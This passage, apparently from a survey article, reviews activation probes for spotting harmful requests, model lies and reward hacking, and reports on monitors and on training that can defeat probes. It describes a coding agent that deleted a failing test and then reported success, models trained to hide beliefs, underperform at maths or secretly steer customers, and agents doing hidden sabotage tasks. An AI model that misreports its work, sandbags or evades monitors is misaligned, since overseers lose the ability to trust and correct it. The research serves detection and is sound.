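Flash and the probe make different mistakes, which is probably why combining them helps. Flash missed fewer multi-turn attacks than the probe, but it flagged 14.09% of the short hard negatives, compared with 6.71% for the probe. Passing too many cases to Flash increased the total error, because Flash replaced correct probe verdicts with wrong ones. Pro was a worse second stage than Flash at every level of spending, even though the researchers didn't count the cost of its reasoning.

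The evidence that the cascade reduces error is weaker than the evidence that it needs little compute. Most of the error bars overlap, and the researchers chose the cascade's settings using the test data, so its measured error is somewhat lower than it would be on new requests. They argue that this effect is small because they tuned little besides the thresholds.

No classifier in the study, with or without a second stage, would reliably stop a determined adversary.

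### Probes in Gemini and later safeguards

The work informed the probes Google has since added to versions of Gemini available to users. Kramár and colleagues describe this deployment as successful but do not report how many requests the live probes flag or how often they are wrong. The experiments also do not show whether a probe that monitors the model's answer, like Anthropic's, would catch attacks missed by one that reads only the request. The researchers propose studying this in future work.

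The need for such filters has grown as the models have become more skilled. In Google's *Gemini 3 Pro Frontier Safety Framework Report* (2025), Gemini 3 Pro solved 11 of 12 hard cybersecurity challenges, compared with 6 for the Gemini 2.5 models, but none of 13 new challenges that simulated complete attacks. Google concluded that the model had reached an early warning level but not the level at which Google would expect severe harm, and said it would keep using safeguards against cyberattacks.

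Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026) lists several layers of protection, including safeguards that operate while the model is in use, the model's training, action against abusive accounts and a programme for trusted users. *Google Launches Gemini 4 Argon With Guardrail-Free Access for Vetted Defenders* (Kovacs, 2026) reports that Google first released the model to selected security specialists through this programme, called Fairwind. Vetting users in advance helps distinguish attackers from defenders who send exactly the same request. A probe that reads only the request must give both the same score, however it combines token scores.

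## Whether harmfulness probes read meaning or wording

A probe can pass a test for harmful requests almost perfectly without having learned what makes a request harmful. Developers usually take their harmful and harmless examples from different collections, which also differ in style. If all the harmful prompts ask for instructions and all the harmless ones are business emails, a probe that recognises requests for instructions will correctly classify every test prompt from those collections. The Gemini tests showed that a probe can do badly on inputs much longer than its training examples. Style and vocabulary can cause similar failures on short prompts, and researchers worry that probes for lies have the same problem.

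Several controls can expose such shortcuts. A classifier that only counts words shows how well prompts can be classified from vocabulary alone. Harmless prompts with alarming words, such as "How can I kill a Python process?", show whether a probe reacts to the words rather than their meaning. Researchers can also replace the harmful content of a prompt while keeping its phrasing, or leave a whole collection of prompts out of training and test the probe on it.

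### Near-perfect accuracy on familiar prompts

In *False Sense of Security*, Wang, Wei and colleagues (2025) used all of these controls on open models from the Gemma, Llama and Qwen families. They trained a support vector machine on the activations at each prompt's last token to separate one harmful collection from one harmless one, using at most 500 prompts from each. Accuracy was above 98% on other prompts from the same two collections.

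In a harder test on seven models, Wang and colleagues trained probes on Alpaca, a collection of everyday instructions, and one of two harmful collections. They then tested the probes on three collections not used in training. Accuracy was 79% to 95% on Dolly, which is harmless, but 0% to 31% on HarmBench and 0.4% to 43% on AdvBench, which are both entirely harmful. They report that accuracy dropped by 15 to 99 percentage points, but their detailed results show drops as small as 4 points for Dolly and drops of at least 56 points for the harmful collections.

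A naive Bayes classifier, which adds up evidence from single words and short phrases, reached 84% to 100% accuracy on familiar data, usually above 95%. Vocabulary was enough to separate the collections, but this doesn't prove that the probes relied on it, because two classifiers can reach the same accuracy in different ways.

The same baseline can also show that activations contain information beyond word counts. In *Deep Minds and Shallow Probes* (2026), word counts predicted whether a text was positive or negative with an AUC of 0.83, compared with 0.97 for a probe. Word counts miss the meaning of phrases such as "not bad".

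### Harmless prompts in a harmful style

Wang and colleagues separated phrasing from content by having GPT-4o replace the harmful parts of prompts with harmless ones of the same grammatical form, such as changing "How to make a bomb" to "How to make a bread". The probes flagged 63% to 92% of these harmless prompts as harmful.

GPT-4o then paraphrased the harmless versions. For AdvBench, the share that the probes flagged fell from 74–79% to 0.2–17%, depending on the model. The content was harmless both times, so the phrasing must have caused most of the false alarms. Single words also caused false alarms. The probes wrongly flagged 40–80% of the 250 safe prompts in XSTest, a collection of harmless questions that contain alarming words, along with harmful counterparts.

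These experiments measure false alarms. Wang and colleagues did not paraphrase the harmful originals, so the results do not show how many harmful requests the probes would miss if the phrasing were unfamiliar. The harmless training examples also came from collections with a different style, so training did little to make the probes distinguish harmful meaning from wording.

When the researchers asked three of the models directly whether requests were harmful, the models correctly classified at least 96.5% of the harmful requests in AdvBench and HarmBench and at least 99.8% of the harmless ones in Alpaca and Dolly. Probes on earlier layers, and probes that used logistic regression or a small neural network, had much the same problems as the original probes.

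*Segment-Level Coherence for Robust Harmful Intent Probing in LLMs* (2026) describes similar false alarms in harmless conversations about game strategy. It proposes a probe that uses evidence from a wider stretch of the conversation, which avoided some of these false alarms. Other cases are harder because the material really is harmful. For example, a security researcher may paste in dangerous instructions to test a filter. *The Entanglement Wall* (2026) tests probes on 70 harmful and 70 harmless requests about the same material. If the two groups' scores overlap, lowering the threshold for blocking a request catches more attackers but also blocks more researchers.

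### Holding out whole collections

Wang and colleagues trained each probe on only two collections. Fomin (2026), in *When Benchmarks Lie*, used 18 collections with a total of 105,000 prompts, including direct requests for harmful content, jailbreaks, and instructions hidden in emails or tool results. Fomin repeatedly trained a probe on 17 collections and tested it on the remaining one. On Llama 3.1 8B, the AUC was 0.996 when training and test prompts came from the same collections and 0.912 when they did not. Across four models, the gap between these two AUCs ranged from 0.080 to 0.165.

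Many collections contain only malicious or only harmless prompts, so a probe can classify their prompts correctly just by recognising the collection. A linear classifier identified the collection from the activations 89% of the time, compared with about 6% for guessing. Fomin removed the 16 directions in activation space that best identified the collections. Recall rose by 21 points on one collection of attacks and fell by 34 on another, and average accuracy dropped slightly. The directions that identify a collection apparently overlap with those that indicate an attack. None of the seven remedies Fomin tested raised average accuracy by more than 0.7 points.

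More varied training data can still help a lot. Oldfield, Torr and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Linear Probes*, trained a linear probe on WildGuardMix, which has about 87,000 training prompts, many of them written to get around safety measures. The table compares its recall on HarmBench with that of the other probes. No probe in the table was trained on HarmBench.

| Study | Model | Training prompts | HarmBench requests flagged |
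|---|---|---|---|
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Alpaca and ForbiddenQuestions | 0% |
| Wang and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | Alpaca and BeaverTails | 16.5% |
| Fomin | Llama 3.1 8B | 16 other collections | 42.8% |
| Oldfield and colleagues | Gemma 3 27B | WildGuardMix | 99% |

The studies also use different layers and tokens, and Fomin's version of HarmBench includes requests that Oldfield and colleagues left out. But the results for Gemma show that linear probes on that model do not always fail almost completely, as they do in the first row.

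The WildGuardMix probe did less well on ToxicChat, where it flagged 12.5% of the harmless prompts and only a third of its flags were correct. Part of the problem is that datasets disagree about what counts as harmful, so a probe can learn its training dataset's definition correctly and still be wrong by another dataset's standard. For example, non-linear probes trained the same way flagged a request for bikini wallpapers, which ToxicChat labels as harmless. Oldfield and colleagues consider such flags reasonable.

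### Why a threshold can fail when AUC stays high

AUC depends only on the order of the scores, so it stays the same if every score in a collection rises or falls by the same amount. Such a shift can still change how many prompts score above a fixed threshold. Suppose that scores in one collection average 0 for harmless prompts and 3 for harmful ones, and that each group's scores follow a bell curve with a standard deviation of 1. A threshold of 1.72 catches 90% of the harmful prompts. The table shows how the same threshold performs on two other collections, one with every score 2 lower and one with every score 2 higher.

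| Collection | Average score, harmless | Average score, harmful | AUC | Harmful prompts flagged | Harmless prompts flagged |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Used to set the threshold | 0 | 3 | 0.98 | 90% | 4% |
| Scores 2 lower | −2 | 1 | 0.98 | 24% | 0.01% |
| Scores 2 higher | 2 | 5 | 0.98 | 99.9% | 61% |

Combining the last two collections in equal parts would lower the AUC to 0.80, because harmless prompts from one would often score higher than harmful prompts from the other. Fomin's figure of 0.912 combines all the collections in this way, so part of the gap may come from scores shifting between collections. The best threshold in Fomin's study ranged from 0.01 to 0.73, depending on the collection.

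Shifted scores may also explain some of Wang and colleagues' lowest results. On a dataset with only harmful prompts, accuracy is the same as recall at one threshold. A recall of 0% means that every prompt scored below the threshold, but these prompts might still have scored higher than harmless ones.

### Reusing a probe on a successor model

In *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation* (2026), Marios Tsatsos studied ranking and thresholds separately. Tsatsos used prompts from XSTest to train probes on four base models with 7 to 32 billion weights, then applied the probes unchanged to two successors of each model. These were the developer's chat model and a distilled model, which DeepSeek had made by training the base model on texts from a stronger reasoning model.

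Tsatsos defines the safety direction as the mean activation for unsafe prompts minus the mean for safe ones. This direction rotated by 30 to 35 degrees in the distilled models and by 17 to 34 degrees in the chat models. Distillation rotated directions based on unrelated properties, such as prompt length, by similar amounts. The AUC on unseen types of XSTest prompts changed by only −0.011 to +0.027.

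A short calculation shows why such a turn does little damage. If the scores of both groups follow bell curves with the same spread, and their means are *d* standard deviations apart, then

AUC = Φ(*d*/√2),

where Φ(*x*) is the share of a standard bell curve below *x*. Turning the safety direction by an angle θ away from the probe's direction reduces the distance to *d* cos θ. A new probe trained on the distilled Llama model had an AUC of 0.930, which corresponds to *d* = 2.09. A turn of 35 degrees would reduce this to 1.71 and the AUC to about 0.886. The old probe actually reached 0.897. The real loss can be smaller than the calculation suggests because activations may also move in directions that do not affect the probe's score.

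The probes also used more than vocabulary. On XSTest, probes on the base models had AUCs of 0.88 to 0.93, while the best text-only classifier reached 0.73. Their lead was smaller on OR-Bench, which contains toxic prompts and harmless ones that sound harmful. There the probes reached 0.67 to 0.84 and the text-only classifier reached 0.64. When Tsatsos compared the same toxic prompts with everyday instructions from Alpaca, every probe scored at least 0.94. A harmfulness probe's AUC therefore depends heavily on which harmless prompts the researcher chooses.

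A threshold that caught 90% of unsafe prompts in XSTest caught only 19% to 34% of toxic prompts in OR-Bench. With the default threshold, the probes on the base models flagged at most 3% of everyday instructions but 29% to 42% of harmless but alarming prompts. The latter share rose to between 38% and 68% on the distilled models, even though the AUC on OR-Bench changed by no more than 0.042.

Changing the threshold cannot separate toxic prompts from harmless ones when their scores overlap. The probe on Qwen2.5-14B had an AUC of 0.70 on OR-Bench. If its scores follow bell curves, a threshold that flags 10% of the harmless prompts would catch only about 30% of the toxic ones. OR-Bench's labels come from its own moderation process, so some of the probe's apparent errors may be labelling mistakes.

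### Asking the model to classify the prompt

Models can recognise harmful requests when asked, so one remedy is to ask before reading the activations. David and Fomin (2026), in *Prompted to Discriminate*, added a short text after the user's prompt, telling the model to begin its answer by classifying the input as "malicious" or "benign". The probe reads the activations at the last token of this text. The system then discards the text and answers the original prompt, so the user's answer doesn't change. Because the check reuses the computation for the prompt, it processes only 29 extra tokens.

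This changes what the activations at the probe's position contain. A language model uses the activations at the last token to predict the next token, so if the next words should name a class, information that helps choose the class is useful there. This is a plausible explanation for the gains, but David and Fomin don't settle on a cause.

They tested three models on 13 collections, nine of which contained malicious prompts, and always left the test collection out of training. The table shows the average change in AUC, multiplied by 100, compared with no added text.

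| Instruction after the prompt | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen3.5 9B | Gemma 4 12B |
|---|---|---|---|
| Read the message carefully | −0.4 | +0.8 | +0.6 |
| Classify it as A or B | +3.6 | +1.2 | +2.7 |
| Classify it as malicious or benign | +3.8 | +0.6 | +3.2 |

Meaningless labels improved the ranking about as much as meaningful ones, so the improvement does not depend on mentioning malice. At a false positive rate of 1%, however, meaningful labels raised average recall from 31% to 51% on Llama and from 18% to 42% on Gemma, but only from 30% to 35% on Qwen. The labels A and B lowered recall on Llama to about 22%.

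David and Fomin also compared the directions from harmless to malicious prompts for different collections of attacks. In Gemma, these directions were about 80 degrees apart on average without any added text and about 26 degrees apart with a request to classify. With the request, a direction calculated from the other collections separated a new collection's attacks from harmless prompts with an AUC of 0.93, up from 0.74. But the AUC rose about as much with any added text, and in Llama it was already 0.93 without any. Llama still gained the most from the request to classify, so smaller angles between the directions cannot fully explain the gains.

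The method improves the ranking but does not make a threshold valid for new data. The harmless test prompts also came mainly from general chat and instruction collections. David and Fomin therefore do not claim that their probe detects harmfulness itself.

### More flexible probes

A linear probe cannot represent the case where two activations indicate harm only in combination. Oldfield and colleagues add products of up to five activations to the linear score. Gemma 3 27B has 5,376 activations per token, so separate weights for every pair would require about 29 million numbers. Instead, the method calculates 64 weighted sums of the activations for each degree *k* and raises them to the *k*th power:

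score = *w*·*x* + *b* + Σₖ Σᵣ λₖᵣ(*u*ₖᵣ·*x*)ᵏ.

The probe can calculate the linear part first and add the higher terms only if the result is uncertain. This often matched the full calculation while using only slightly more weights per prompt than a linear probe.

The overall gain was small, between 0.04 and 1.4 points of F1 on the WildGuardMix test set across four models. F1 combines recall with the share of flags that are correct. Accuracy improved by up to 10 points for a few kinds of harm, such as requests for private information about individuals. The choice of test data mattered more. The linear probes scored 95 to 98 on prompts held back from the training set but only 83 to 88 on the separate test set.

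A more flexible classifier can also more easily learn the peculiarities of the collection it is trained on. In Fomin's tests on unseen collections, a small neural network had an AUC of 0.841, compared with 0.912 for the linear probe.

### What a reported accuracy establishes

In *Safety Beyond the Interface*, Khatri, Prabhu and Neogi (2026) report F1 scores of 99, 83 and 84 on three prompt collections for probes that read the final activations of Llama 3.1 8B. The probes are six-layer neural networks with 12.6 million weights. They conclude that the model already represents harm in a linearly separable form, but their results do not support linear separability because the probes are nonlinear. The score of 99 is for direct requests only, because they left out that collection's disguised attacks. In their comparison with general safety classifiers, the probes had the advantage of training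 on prompts from the same collections as the test.

The scores show that the activations contain enough information to separate most harmful examples from harmless ones within each collection. Khatri and colleagues did not test a classifier based on word counts or hold out a collection, so this information could be mostly vocabulary and style. An operator also cannot infer from an F1 score of 99 how many attacks the probe would catch elsewhere or how many security researchers it would block. To estimate that, the operator would have to fix the threshold, then test the probe on attacks from unfamiliar sources and on harmless requests from its own users, including those that sound dangerous.

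## Detecting lies and reward hacking

Lies and reward hacking may be easier to detect than invented facts, because the model may represent the output as faulty. When a model invents a date of birth, its activations may contain no sign that the date is wrong. *Did you lie?* (Cooney, Africa and Irving, 2026) defines a lie as a false statement that the model believes to be false, whether or not it intends to deceive anyone. Reward hacking means earning a high score by cheating on a task, for example by writing code that passes the visible tests without solving the problem.

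*Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Selena Zhang, 2026) describes a coding agent that had to update a set of tests. The agent deleted a test that it failed to convert and mentioned the deletion in its reasoning, but marked the tests as converted in its final report. It had information that contradicted its report, which a probe could look for in its activations.

Labelling is harder for the same reason. A developer can look up a date of birth, but to label a statement as a lie, they must know what the model believes. A model trained to claim that the sky is green might still believe it is blue, might have come to believe it is green, or might repeat the phrase without any belief about it. The model gives the same answer in all three cases, but it is lying only in the first.

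### A probe trained on short facts

Goldowsky-Dill, Chughtai and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting Strategic Deception Using Linear Probes*, trained their probe on simple facts from Azaria and Mitchell's collection, combined with instructions to be either honest or deceptive. They cut off each fact five words before its end and trained the probe on the activations at the last five tokens before the cut. Both conditions used the same unfinished sentences, so the probe could not rely on the wording of false statements, though it could still respond to the instructions.

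Detecting lies that the model had not been instructed to tell was a harder test for the probe. According to *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026), the test scenarios included insider trading, where the model deceived spontaneously. Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues reported a recall of at least 96% at a false positive rate of 1%.

Cooney and colleagues could reproduce this result only by repeating an apparent mistake in the published code. The threshold was meant to be the 99th percentile of the average scores of ordinary answers, so that it would flag 1% of them. The code instead took the 99th percentile of individual token scores, pooled across all the answers. With the threshold corrected, recall on a set of role-playing scenarios fell from 96% to 73.2%. This drop means the original threshold was too low, so it must have flagged more than 1% of ordinary answers.

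Natarajan, Jain and colleagues (2026) report in *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* that earlier probes sometimes flagged harmless creative writing as deceptive. They found that the instructions used to produce the training examples explained 70% of a probe's performance. Probes aimed at specific kinds of deception, such as concealment or exaggeration, were 20% more accurate on average across ten scenarios.

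Cooney and colleagues retrained the Goldowsky-Dill probe on this more varied data but found no general improvement. The median balanced accuracy across their models fell slightly, from 0.84 to 0.81. Balanced accuracy is the average of recall and the share of honest answers that a detector lets through, and a score of 0.5 is chance.

### Models with verified beliefs

To test a lie detector, researchers need examples in which they can show that the model believes the opposite of what it says. Showing this is itself a form of lie detection. Cooney and colleagues of the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) point out that a test can therefore contain only lies that somebody can already detect by other means.

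They surveyed seven families of published models that other researchers had trained to hide something, and found little evidence that these models held the beliefs they were supposedly lying about. Many of the models were based on Llama 3.3 70B, which describes itself unreliably. The unmodified Llama model admitted to hidden habits, such as inventing citations, on 17.5% to 20% of the relevant questions, although nobody had trained it to have them. Two Qwen models admitted to such habits on at most 2.5%.

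Wrong answer keys can also produce false labels. One existing test counts a wrong answer about a dangerous topic as a lie if the model answers correctly when the question is phrased harmlessly. Cooney and colleagues had another language model check the samples from Llama 3.3 70B. It disagreed with the answer key on 34% of the supposed lies, so some of those answers may have been correct.

The researchers therefore trained models to lie. For each hidden behaviour, they wrote a set of instructions, such as to assume that the user is a woman but deny knowing the user's gender. A base model answered about 2,000 questions under these instructions, and GPT-5.5 made small edits to the answers. The researchers then fine-tuned the model on the edited answers without the instructions. They did this for seven behaviours on each of two 27-billion-parameter Qwen models. One of the 14 resulting models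 did not lie consistently enough, which left 13.

All 13 models write out their reasoning before they answer. The researchers kept only answers whose reasoning clearly showed the hidden belief. In one example, the model wrote in its reasoning that the user was female, then answered that it had no information about the user's gender.

The training examples contained reasoning of this kind, so a model could have learned to write it by rote. As a further check, Cooney and colleagues asked new questions that involve the belief only indirectly. For example, a model with the hidden belief used the feminine forms "allée" and "contente" when asked to translate into French a sentence about a trip to the bakery. The gender models based on Qwen 3.5 acted on their belief in 60% of such cases, and those based on Qwen 3.6 did so in 78%. The models trained to underperform in mathematics reasoned about doing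 so on 94% of new maths questions.

### Four detectors on prompted and trained liars

Cooney and colleagues compared the Goldowsky-Dill probe with three other detectors:

- The Did-You-Lie probe asks the model whether it lied in its last message and reads the activations at its "yes" or "no".
- The unrelated-questions classifier asks 50 yes-or-no questions on other subjects and looks for a pattern in the probabilities of the two answers. It does not use activations.
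- The judge is GPT-5.5 Pro, which reads the model's written reasoning along with its answer.

The first experiment tested lies told on request. In it, 31 open models, with 2 billion to 1 trillion weights, answered trivia questions under 64 prompts that encouraged honesty and 64 that encouraged lying. Each model got only questions that it answered correctly under a neutral prompt.

All four detectors did better on more capable models, with rank correlations of 0.41 to 0.71 between balanced accuracy and a general capability index. For the judge, this trend is partly due to some models not writing out their reasoning by default. The judge's balanced accuracy was 0.52 to 0.60 on those models (Llama 3.3 70B and the Gemma 2 and 3 models) and at least 0.74 on every other model.

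On the trained liars, every detector except the judge did much worse. The table gives medians.

| Detector | Balanced accuracy, prompted lies | Balanced accuracy, trained liars | AUC, prompted lies | AUC, trained liars |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Goldowsky-Dill probe | 0.85 | 0.52 | 0.91 | 0.75 |
| Did-You-Lie probe | 0.81 | 0.65 | 0.87 | 0.75 |
| Unrelated questions | 0.85 | 0.50 | 0.93 | 0.62 |

The drop may be even larger for the Did-You-Lie probe. Its balanced accuracy on prompted lies was 0.93 and 0.88 for the two Qwen models before the researchers modified them to lie.

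Part of the collapse comes from badly placed thresholds, which Cooney and colleagues had set using answers to everyday instructions. The Goldowsky-Dill probe still had an AUC of 0.75, meaning it scored a randomly chosen lie above a randomly chosen honest answer 75% of the time. But even with the best threshold, its balanced accuracy would be only about 0.68 if the scores for lies and honest answers followed bell curves with the same spread.

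The two probes also failed for different reasons. When the researchers put the gender instructions in the prompt of an unmodified Qwen 3.5 model, the Did-You-Lie probe reached a balanced accuracy of 0.85, so the fine-tuning seems to have caused its later failure. The Goldowsky-Dill probe performed at chance even on the prompted model, which suggests that it does not detect this kind of lie.

The judge kept a balanced accuracy of 0.82, but the test favoured it because Cooney and colleagues had selected the lies by checking that the model's reasoning revealed its belief, and the judge read that reasoning. A model that did not write down its hidden belief would be harder to catch this way. AISI's *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (2026) reports that several properties that make AI systems possible to monitor are weakening.

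No lie detector can catch a model that sincerely believes its harmful statements. *Why Safety Probes Catch Liars But Miss Fanatics* (2026) compares two versions of Gemma 3 4B that are similarly hostile in selected situations. In the model's middle layers, a probe for deceptive intent had a detection rate of 100% on the deceptive version and 0% on the sincere one. Its rate was 38% on the unmodified model, which should have counted as honest.

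### How a model might encode deception

A probe trained on one kind of lie can be systematically wrong about another. The research group EleutherAI tested five linear probes, and each gave honest answers significantly higher deception scores than lies on at least one unfamiliar dataset. *Probe Generalization as Subspace Selection for OOD Deception Detection* offers a possible explanation. The directions in activation space that a probe weights most heavily seem to reflect surface features of its training data, while the directions that work on other data represent the contrast between honesty and deception more abstractly.

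*Pressure-Testing Deception Probes in LLMs* (2026) examines such failures in Gemma 3 models with 1 to 27 billion weights. It tests four hypotheses about how the models encode deception:

- **A single direction.** Every lie moves the activations the same way, so one direction is enough to detect them all.
- **A subspace.** Lies move the activations along several directions, in any combination.
- **A cone.** Lies combine several directions, but only with positive weights. A lie can involve more or less of each direction but never its opposite.
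- **Uncertainty.** The probe detects high entropy in the model's next-token probabilities, not deception.

The results contradict the single-direction hypothesis, because one direction alone gave an AUC of only 0.61 to 0.80. They also contradict the uncertainty hypothesis. The correlation between probe scores and entropy was never stronger than 0.454, and removing the part of the signal related to entropy changed the AUC by at most 0.004.

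The evidence on whether deception spans several directions is less clear. In one study, deception did not form a statistically significant subspace in any of the domains tested, yet probes with five or more dimensions recovered the signal. The study concludes that many features contribute, each too weak to stand out alone. Linear probes could still work, since a weighted sum can combine many weak features.

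On clean data, the linear probes had an AUC of at least 0.998, but their performance collapsed when the style of the text changed. Training on several styles raised the average AUC on unseen styles to between 0.979 and 0.983. Probes had seemed to become more fragile on larger models, but the varied training worked on both the 4-billion-parameter and the 27-billion-parameter model. The study therefore attributes the fragility to narrow training data rather than the probes' design or the models' size.

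### Training on 163,000 transcripts

In *Telling FIBS*, Hollinsworth, Spies and colleagues (2026) at the research organisation FAR.AI tried to solve this problem with far more data. They assembled a training set called FIBS, with 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources. They estimate that 0.74% of the labels are wrong, using Claude Fable 5's judgements as the reference.

Half of the transcripts contain a falsehood. Most of these falsehoods are "contextual", meaning they contradict something earlier in the conversation, such as a tool result. These can be labeled from the transcript alone, so the same example works for any model capable enough to understand it. Identifying an "introspective" falsehood requires further knowledge about the model, such as whether it has the goal it denies.

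About three quarters of the transcripts end with a question about an earlier answer, and the label depends only on the final reply.

| Earlier answer | Reply to "Did you answer accurately?" | Label of the reply |
|---|---|---|
| True | Yes | Honest |
| True | No | False |
| False | Yes | False |
| False | No | Honest |

A linear probe can succeed here only if the model's activations already represent whether the reply matches the facts. If the four cases are equally common, the word "Yes" and a false statement earlier in the text each occur equally often with both labels, so neither one alone predicts the label. No weighted sum of the two would work either.

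The researchers trained four kinds of probe on six layers of each model. The first two read only the last token, using either a linear classifier or a small neural network for each layer. The third, called EFC, also uses how activations vary together across tokens. The fourth, the "axial" probe, is a small transformer with roughly 7 to 8 million weights that combines information across tokens and layers.

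One way to use a probe is to add a question such as "Did you respond truthfully?" and fill in the model's reply, once as "Yes" and once as "No". The final score is the probe's score for "Yes" minus its score for "No". For example, if the probe gives 3 to "Yes" and −1 to "No" after a lie, and −1 to "Yes" and 3 to "No" after an honest answer, the final scores are 4 and −4. If an unusual writing style adds 5 to every probe score, "Yes" gets 8 after the lie and 4 after the honest answer, so a threshold of 1 on the "Yes" score alone would flag both. The final scores would still be 4 and −4, because the added 5 cancels out in the subtraction.

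### Catching agents with a hidden task

Hollinsworth and colleagues then tested the probes on agents that used software tools. The agent had an ordinary task in every run, and in some runs it also had instructions to carry out a hidden task that the user had not asked for. The tests used 700 runs in 14 scenarios from SHADE-Arena and 3,140 runs in BashArena, both designed for studying sabotage. Claude Haiku 5.5 marked the step where the agent began the hidden task. The probe had to flag that step and all later ones, but no earlier steps and no steps in ordinary runs.

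The researchers compared the probes with language-model monitors that read the agent's actions but not its reasoning or system prompt. On SHADE-Arena, the best probe reached an AUC of 0.987 and the best of these monitors reached 0.977. On BashArena, the figures were 0.980 and 0.976.

The gap was much wider at a strict threshold with a 1% false positive rate, where the EFC probe on Qwen3.5-397B flagged 25 to 28 percentage points more of the hidden-task steps than Kimi K3, a large open model used as a monitor. The probes also cost far less to run. Their AUC on SHADE-Arena rose with no sign of levelling off as the training set grew to about 153,000 transcripts.

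The comparison is less even than these figures suggest. The agent had read an instruction to pursue a hidden task. The monitors did not see this instruction, but the agent's activations could contain traces of it. An agent that decided to cheat on its own would have no such instruction in its context. The researchers also set each detector's threshold using the test's own harmless steps, which avoids the threshold shifts that hurt the probes in Cooney and colleagues' study. Monitors from commercial providers did worse than the best open ones because the providers blocked many of the requests.

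Off-policy training data, meaning text that the monitored model did not write, was less of an obstacle than one might expect. Other models wrote nearly all of FIBS, yet the probes worked on the agents' own actions. Anthropic describes the hypothesis that earlier lie detectors failed because off-policy data taught them the wrong features.

FIBS is still largely artificial, and only 5.5% of its transcripts contain written reasoning. FAR.AI followed it in November with *SynthDeception* (2026), a synthetic dataset of more realistic agent scenarios in several domains. FAR.AI uses SynthDeception to train new probes and to test the FIBS probes on models of different sizes.

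### Different results on the same kinds of liar

Hollinsworth and colleagues also tested their probes on seven of the models that Cooney and colleagues had trained to lie, and on one of their own. Each model denied having various hidden goals, including one it did have. The probes did much better than in the earlier study.

| | Cooney and colleagues | Hollinsworth and colleagues |
|---|---|---|
| Training data | Narrow sets of facts or questions | 163,016 transcripts from 28 sources |
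| Layers read by each probe | One | Six |
| Liars | 13, based on Qwen 3.5 and 3.6 | 8, based on Qwen 3.6 |
| Threshold | Set on everyday instructions | Set on each liar's honest answers |
| Median AUC | 0.75 (both probes) | 0.91 (axial probe) |

The gap in AUC could come from more data, more layers or the choice of liars, but not from the thresholds. The two studies do not show how much each of the three contributed.

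It is also unclear whether detecting the liars required a probe. A simpler detector, which compares the model's probabilities of admitting and denying that it was untruthful, had the same median AUC of 0.91. On the agent tasks, however, the best probe clearly outperformed this self-report method at a false positive rate of 1%.

The axial probe's AUC was between 0.904 and 0.997 on five of the eight lying models, 0.81 and 0.83 on the two gender models, and 0.63 on the one that underperformed in mathematics. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that this last model does not believe it has the hidden goal when asked about it. The AUC on this model rose to 0.93 when the conversation already contained an example of the behaviour.

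This explanation shows how hard it is to verify a model's beliefs. The researchers had kept only denials that a monitor flagged as lies after reading the model's reasoning. Either the model did not hold the belief, in which case its written reasoning was misleading and the label was wrong, or it did and the probe missed a lie. Cooney and colleagues' labels are open to the same doubt because they also depend on written reasoning.

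FAR.AI built a model that secretly steers business customers towards a fictional cloud provider but treats users of the free version normally. When the model denied this goal to business customers, the probe caught 94% of the lies at a false positive rate of 2%. When it gave the same denial to free users, the probe caught only 2%. Hollinsworth and colleagues suggest that the model takes on a different persona for free users, and that this persona does not believe it has the goal. If so, an auditor who questions a model in the wrong setting could miss a goal that it pursues elsewhere.

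The probes also did well on falsehoods that researchers had not trained into the models. Models from China often repeat official positions when asked politically sensitive questions. On 90 such questions, all four kinds of probe had an AUC of at least 0.98 on every model except the smallest. Claude Haiku 4.5 had labelled these answers from their text, so the probes may partly have recognised the content or style of official statements.

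### Reward hacking and false alarms

Reward hacking in code is easier to label, because a developer can run the program. *Decodability is Not Causality* (2026) describes a probe trained to distinguish correct programs from ones with hard-coded answers, which pass the visible tests but fail hidden ones. For instance, if the visible tests check only the squares of 2 and 3, a program can pass by returning 4 for 2 and 9 for 3, but fail on 5.

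These labels identify cheating but don't establish what the model believed. A probe could succeed by recognising what hard-coded programs look like, which a text monitor can also do. Failing hidden tests would not be enough to label a program as cheating, since an honest attempt with a bug also fails them.

Hollinsworth and colleagues cite *Monitoring and discovering reward hacking with internal representations during LLM evaluations* (Bergen, Bhalla and colleagues, 2026) as a sign that probes are promising for this purpose. That paper comes from Goodfire, which sells tools for inspecting models and so has a commercial interest in the method.

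*AgentDecept* (2026) tested a probe for detecting falsification by agents working under pressure. Its AUC was 0.979, but it caught only 56.8% of cases at a false positive rate of 2% and 18.9% at a rate of 1%. The probe read the activations of GLM-4.7-Flash as it processed recordings of Gemini's behaviour. Because the probe had no access to Gemini's own activations, it could only detect signs of falsification in the recorded text.

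Zhang found that agents seriously misrepresented their success in about 2% of 8,600 real coding sessions. Suppose a probe with the error rates reported in *AgentDecept* checks 10,000 such sessions, of which 200 contain a serious misrepresentation. At a false positive rate of 2%, it would flag about 114 of these 200 sessions and 196 honest ones, so 37% of its flags would be correct. At a false positive rate of 1%, it would flag about 38 of the 200 and 98 honest sessions, so only 28% would be correct, because the stricter threshold removes half of the false alarms but two thirds of the correct flags. This example has one check per session, but the false positive rates in *AgentDecept* are per turn, so long sessions would produce more false alarms.

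## Training a model against its own probes

The filters on Claude and Gemini leave the model unchanged, but a developer can also train a model to avoid faults by adding a penalty whenever a probe detects one. If this works, there are fewer faulty outputs to filter. Goodfire's method for repairing false claims also used probes in training, but its reward probes read a frozen copy of the original model. When the probe reads the model being trained, training can lower the penalty either by reducing the faults or by changing the model's activations so that the probe no longer detects them.

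### How training can defeat a probe

The second outcome is an example of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target. The invented network with two activations shows how this can happen. Its probe computed *x*₁ + 4*x*₂ − 8.5 and flagged every output above zero. If training lowers *x*₂ by 2 for every output, and the later layers adapt so that the outputs stay the same, every score falls by 8. The highest score drops from 6.5 to −1.5, so the probe flags nothing, although the model still makes the same mistakes.

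This damage is easy to repair, because the AUC is still 0.81 and a threshold of −8 would restore the probe. The damage would be worse if training removed the difference between faulty and normal outputs from the layer, or encoded it in a form that linear probes cannot detect, because new thresholds or weights would not help.

### The dispute over interpretability in training

In *The Most Forbidden Technique* (2025), Zvi Mowshowitz argues that developers should train only on a model's outputs and never on what interpretability tools find inside it. Developers use those tools to detect misbehavior. If they train a model against a probe and the probe stops flagging a fault, the fault may be gone, or it may remain in a form the probe can't detect.

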